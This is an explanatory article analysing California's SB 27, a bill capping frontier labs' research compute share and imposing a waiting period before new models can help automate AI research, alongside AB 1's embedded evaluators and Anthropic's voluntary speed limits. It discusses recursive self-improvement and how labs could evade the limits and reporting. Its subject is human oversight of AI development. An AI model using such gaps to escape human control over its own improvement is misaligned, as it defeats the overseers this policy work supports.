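State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on December 7, 2026. Its sponsors are Bonta and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. Two days later, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, published a detailed reading of the bill, *Analyzing SB 27*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project on it, so their criticisms are more telling than their praise.

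According to their analysis, two limits would start on April 1, 2027:

- A **research compute cap** would set the largest share of its compute that a company could use for frontier AI research and development. Training, experiments and running AI agents for research would all count.
- A **waiting period** would begin whenever a model's weights last changed. Until it ended, the company could train and test the model, sell access to it, and use it for safety and security. It couldn't use the model to automate frontier AI research, or use the model's output to make material improvements to the design or training of frontier models.

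The bill leaves the cap's percentage and the length of the wait blank. Both limits would apply to any company that had trained a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP and had spent over $1 billion, including staff pay, on frontier AI research in the past 12 months. Becker said this would cover the five fastest-moving labs but didn't name them.

Each of these companies would also publish a monthly report on how it divided its compute among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Lifland and colleagues add that the reports would describe what the company's models can do and include surveys of staff on how much AI speeds up their work.

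California's Office of Emergency Services would review the cap and the wait every quarter. From July 2027 it could also slow AI progress in other ways or require a company to use a minimum share of its compute for safety. It would first have to justify each step with formal findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*.

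Only the attorney general could enforce the law. A court could order a company to comply and fine it up to $1 million per violation per day or a percentage of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever was higher. That percentage is also blank, and it matters a great deal. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, or nearly $14 million a day. If a third of that had been over the limit, a fine of $1 million a day would have added only about a fifth to the cost of the excess. A daily fine of 0.1% of annual revenue would take more than a third of a company's revenue over a year-long violation.

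The April start date is ambitious. The legislature begins its main work on January 4, and a California law normally takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of each house vote to treat it as urgent.

### A 40% cap in practice

Suppose the legislature sets the cap at 40%, and a company uses 60 of its 100 units of compute for research. This is close to Anthropic's position in 2025, when training made up about 60% of its estimated spending on training and inference. The company can comply in two ways:

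| | Research | Other uses | Total | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cap | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60% |
| Move compute out of research | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40% |
| Add compute for other uses | 60 | 90 | 150 | 40% |

In the first case, the company moves 20 units, a third of its research compute, to customers or safety work. In the second, it keeps all 60 units in research and buys another 50 for other uses, so it meets the same cap without slowing its research.

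Few companies could buy that much compute at once, but the largest are growing quickly anyway. The combined speed of the world's AI chips recently grew by a factor of 2.6 in a year. If the company in the example grew at that rate for a year, it would have 156 units of research compute without the cap. A 40% cap would allow it 104, still 73% more than it had before the cap. The company would reach each level of research compute about five months later with the cap than without it, but its research compute would keep growing just as fast.

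The Office of Emergency Services could use the quarterly reviews to fix this. To hold the company's research compute at 60 units for a year, it would have to lower the cap from 60% to 23% in steps. Alternatively, the legislature could limit the amount of research compute instead of its share, but officials would then have to decide how much each company deserved.

A cap on all research avoids the problem OpenAI had in August, when most of the chips freed from its Astra-class models went to reinforcement learning on other models. SB 27 would count both uses as research, so moving chips between them wouldn't bring a company any closer to the cap.

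### A waiting period as a speed limit

The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a more capable one. It would limit how quickly one generation could follow another.

If a company finishes a model on June 1 and the waiting period is 60 days, it can start using the model to help with research on July 31. If engineers retrain the model on July 20, a new 60-day wait begins, and they can't use the new version for research until September 18. They could still use the June version from July 31 if they kept a copy.

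Suppose a company needs a model's help for B days to build the next one, and has to wait W days before it can use that help. A rough estimate of the number of generations in a year is:

generations = 365 ÷ (B + W)

| Days of work per generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 7 | 52.1 | 17.4 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

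A wait makes little difference while each generation takes half a year, but it would make a large difference if AI cut that to weeks. With a 90-day wait, each model could help build the next only about four times a year, however fast research became. The formula somewhat overstates the slowdown because researchers can keep working with the previous model during the wait.

Lifland and colleagues favor combining the cap with the wait because the cap would slow companies immediately, while the wait would matter most once AI had taken over the research. They think the bill could gain "quite optimistically, a year or so" for safety research and negotiating longer-lasting limits.

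The wait also gives a company a reason to use its newest model for safety work first, since that is one of the few things the model is allowed to do inside the company. But safety work is hard to separate from other work. For example, an agent that finds out why a training run is unstable may make the run both safer and more efficient. Lifland and colleagues worry that the definition of safety work is too vague to enforce.

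### Ways around the limits

The wait covers only models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and the cap may not cover research that uses only smaller ones. Lifland and colleagues consider this the bill's biggest flaw. They think a new model below the limit could probably already outperform the older, larger models a company could use during a wait of several months.

That depends on very fast progress in training methods. Matching a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP using only 10²⁵ FLOP within four months would require progress about seven times as fast as Epoch AI estimated in 2024. The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently sped up by a similar factor, but bigger training runs may explain part of the speedup.

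Distillation could be quicker. A company could train a small model on the answers of its newest large one and use the small model for research straight away. The bill restricts using a new model's output to improve frontier models, but the small model wouldn't be a frontier model, so the company might argue this was legal. Lifland and colleagues recommend removing or revising the exemption. The change would put little burden on small developers, because the limits would still apply only to companies that spend over $1 billion on research.

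The bill counts operations but lets each developer choose how to measure them. A company might train with 16-bit numbers but serve customers with 8-bit ones, which chips can process about twice as fast. In the earlier example, the 40 units used for customers could then count as 80, and research would fall from 60% of the total to 43% even if the company reassigned no chips. A developer could also assign its chips to make the research share look as small as possible, especially if it had many types of chip.

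Regulators could avoid much of this by requiring every company to measure compute the same way, such as in chip-hours weighted by each chip's speed at a fixed bit length. They would still have to decide how to classify work with two purposes. If an agent writes code for both a customer product and a training system, the company could reasonably count its compute under either purpose.

According to Lifland and colleagues, the monthly reports would not have to be verified until October 1, 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the Office of Emergency Services would have no power to audit companies before then. During that time, officials would depend heavily on honest companies and whistleblowers. Press coverage has nonetheless generally described the reports as independently verified.

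A start-up below the spending limit could rent a large developer's new model and use it for AI research on the day of its release, and this work wouldn't count towards the developer's cap. If the start-up found a better training method, the developer could license the method or buy the start-up. A regulator could more easily spot a contract that paid the start-up to do the research, so the bill could at least count research that a developer commissions towards the cap.

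A developer might also avoid the law by doing more of its research on models below 10²⁵ FLOP, because only spending related to larger models counts towards the $1 billion.

Legislators could fix most of these problems by rewriting a few definitions, but the timing may be harder to fix. One of the AI Futures Project's forecasters thinks there is an even chance that AI will surpass the best human AI researchers by May 2027, and the others expect it later that year. Those are among the earliest forecasts, but if they are right, even a law that took effect on schedule would be in force for only weeks or months before companies could automate most of their research.

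### Amodei's proposal and Anthropic's two weeks

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a similar limit in federal law. The legislation would have five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and government control over the pace of frontier development. The speed limits would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, which he considers "both infeasible and undesirable".

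Anthropic has adopted its own, much shorter wait of 14 days before using new frontier models to improve future AI, and the period could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

| | Length of wait | Status | Most generations in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own rule | 14 days | Voluntary | 26 |
| Amodei's proposal | 60 to 90 days | Suggested for federal law | 4 to 6 |
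| SB 27 | Blank | State bill | Depends on the number chosen |

Competition explains much of the difference between the first two rows, since a law would delay Anthropic's American rivals too. Two weeks is long enough for quick automated tests and some expert probing, but too short for something like the laboratory trial of biological risks that Anthropic supported. At Anthropic's present pace, a 14-day wait probably won't slow its research much, and the company can shorten the wait whenever it likes. But to follow the rule, the company must build systems that keep a new model away from its researchers, and a longer wait would need the same systems.

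Anthropic is also delaying its next model by six weeks and moving over 100 staff to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new frontier models. This pause keeps a model from customers, but the company may still use it for research. SB 27 does the reverse, letting a company sell a new model from the first day but not use it to speed up its own research.

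Selling a model before the company's own researchers can use it brings the model under outside scrutiny. The wait also costs the company less, because it can earn money from the model while its researchers use an older one. Customers could misuse the model, but other rules deal with that danger.

OpenAI's position is less clear. Its chief scientist has proposed common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and Mowshowitz describes the company as wanting to pace development too. In December, several employees commented on the California bills. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Jason Wolfe supported both SB 27 and a companion bill, AB 1, and Leo Gao was very excited. An employee who posts as Roon liked AB 1 but had mixed feelings about SB 27 because of the cap on a fraction of compute. These are personal views and don't commit OpenAI to supporting either bill.

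### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside specialists who have access similar to an employee's, but the arrangement is voluntary and the company can end it. Amodei writes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry.

AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on the same day as SB 27, would legally require large frontier developers to accept oversight from evaluators assigned by the state, so a company couldn't choose a friendly one. Developers would have to assess and address severe threats, including recursive self-improvement, both before using a model internally and before releasing it. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek. The bill would also lower SB 53's threshold from 10²⁶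 to 10²⁵ FLOP.

These provisions would address the gaps Kwon and Casper found. An evaluator with access to the company's systems could notice a new internal model without waiting for a quarterly summary and ask staff what the model was doing. The evaluator might not be able to stop a run, but could alert an agency with the power to do so.

Evaluators could also help enforce SB 27 by sampling jobs that a company had labelled as customer service or safety work and checking what those jobs did. This would be especially useful before October 2028, while nobody else has to verify the compute reports. It would work only if the final text of AB 1 let evaluators see job records and share their findings with the attorney general. They would also need enough staff, since a company may run thousands of jobs a day.

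### The case against legal limits

Ideas like Amodei's have some support outside Anthropic. Microsoft has called for graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, wants governments to define a safe frontier in law. Terry (2026) goes too far in writing, in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, that Amodei's ideas have met a "chilly reception" outside the company. But opponents have some serious objections.

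The most common objection to such limits is that they would help China. A California law can slow Google or OpenAI but has little power over a company training models in Beijing. Amodei accepts the premise that authoritarian states mustn't build powerful AI first. In Mowshowitz's summary, his answer is that the US has other ways to slow China down and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Partly for that reason, Amodei supports three bills on chips and chipmaking equipment, including the Chip Security Act.

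The large American lead in compute supports his argument. If American companies developed new abilities later, Chinese developers that learn from the outputs of American models would also get them later. But the lead in compute doesn't directly determine how many months ahead American models are. If the gap between the best American and Chinese models is short, a series of 90-day waits could use up much of it. Officials would therefore need to be able to shorten the wait as well as lengthen it, which the quarterly reviews in SB 27 would allow.

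Another objection is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. Mowshowitz replies that the California bills place meaningful restrictions only on frontier labs, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would be worse off than smaller rivals. This is a good answer to the usual version of the charge, but a percentage cap could still favour some large companies over others. Under a 40% cap, a company would need one and a half units of other work for each unit of research compute. A company with 90 units serving customers could use 60 for research, while a newer lab with only 10 units serving customers could use fewer than 7, even if it had plenty of money and chips. The cap would suit companies that already have many customers and push the others to find some quickly. A limit on the amount of research compute, rather than its share, wouldn't have this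 effect.

One argument for legislation is that competitors that privately agree to hold back their products or research risk breaking antitrust law, whereas companies that each obey the same statute don't need an agreement. US courts also generally protect companies that jointly lobby for a law, even one that would reduce competition. But the monthly reports could cause a related problem. If every lab publishes how much compute it uses for research, its rivals can see when it slows down and match it without talking. Reporting the details only to officials would reduce that risk but also limit public scrutiny.

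Some lawmakers want to go further than SB 27. Another package introduced the same day includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). Both the outgoing governor, Gavin Newsom, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, support new AI rules (Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026)), but either might not sign a cap on research.

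Congress could also overrule California. A bipartisan draft of the Great American AI Act, not yet formally introduced, would create a federal framework and, for three years, block state laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Amodei wants any federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas, and doesn't want compliance to protect companies from being sued. A single national rule would be simpler for companies and harder to avoid by moving work between states. But if Congress blocked state limits without setting its own, the companies would again decide how much of their compute to use for building more capable AI.
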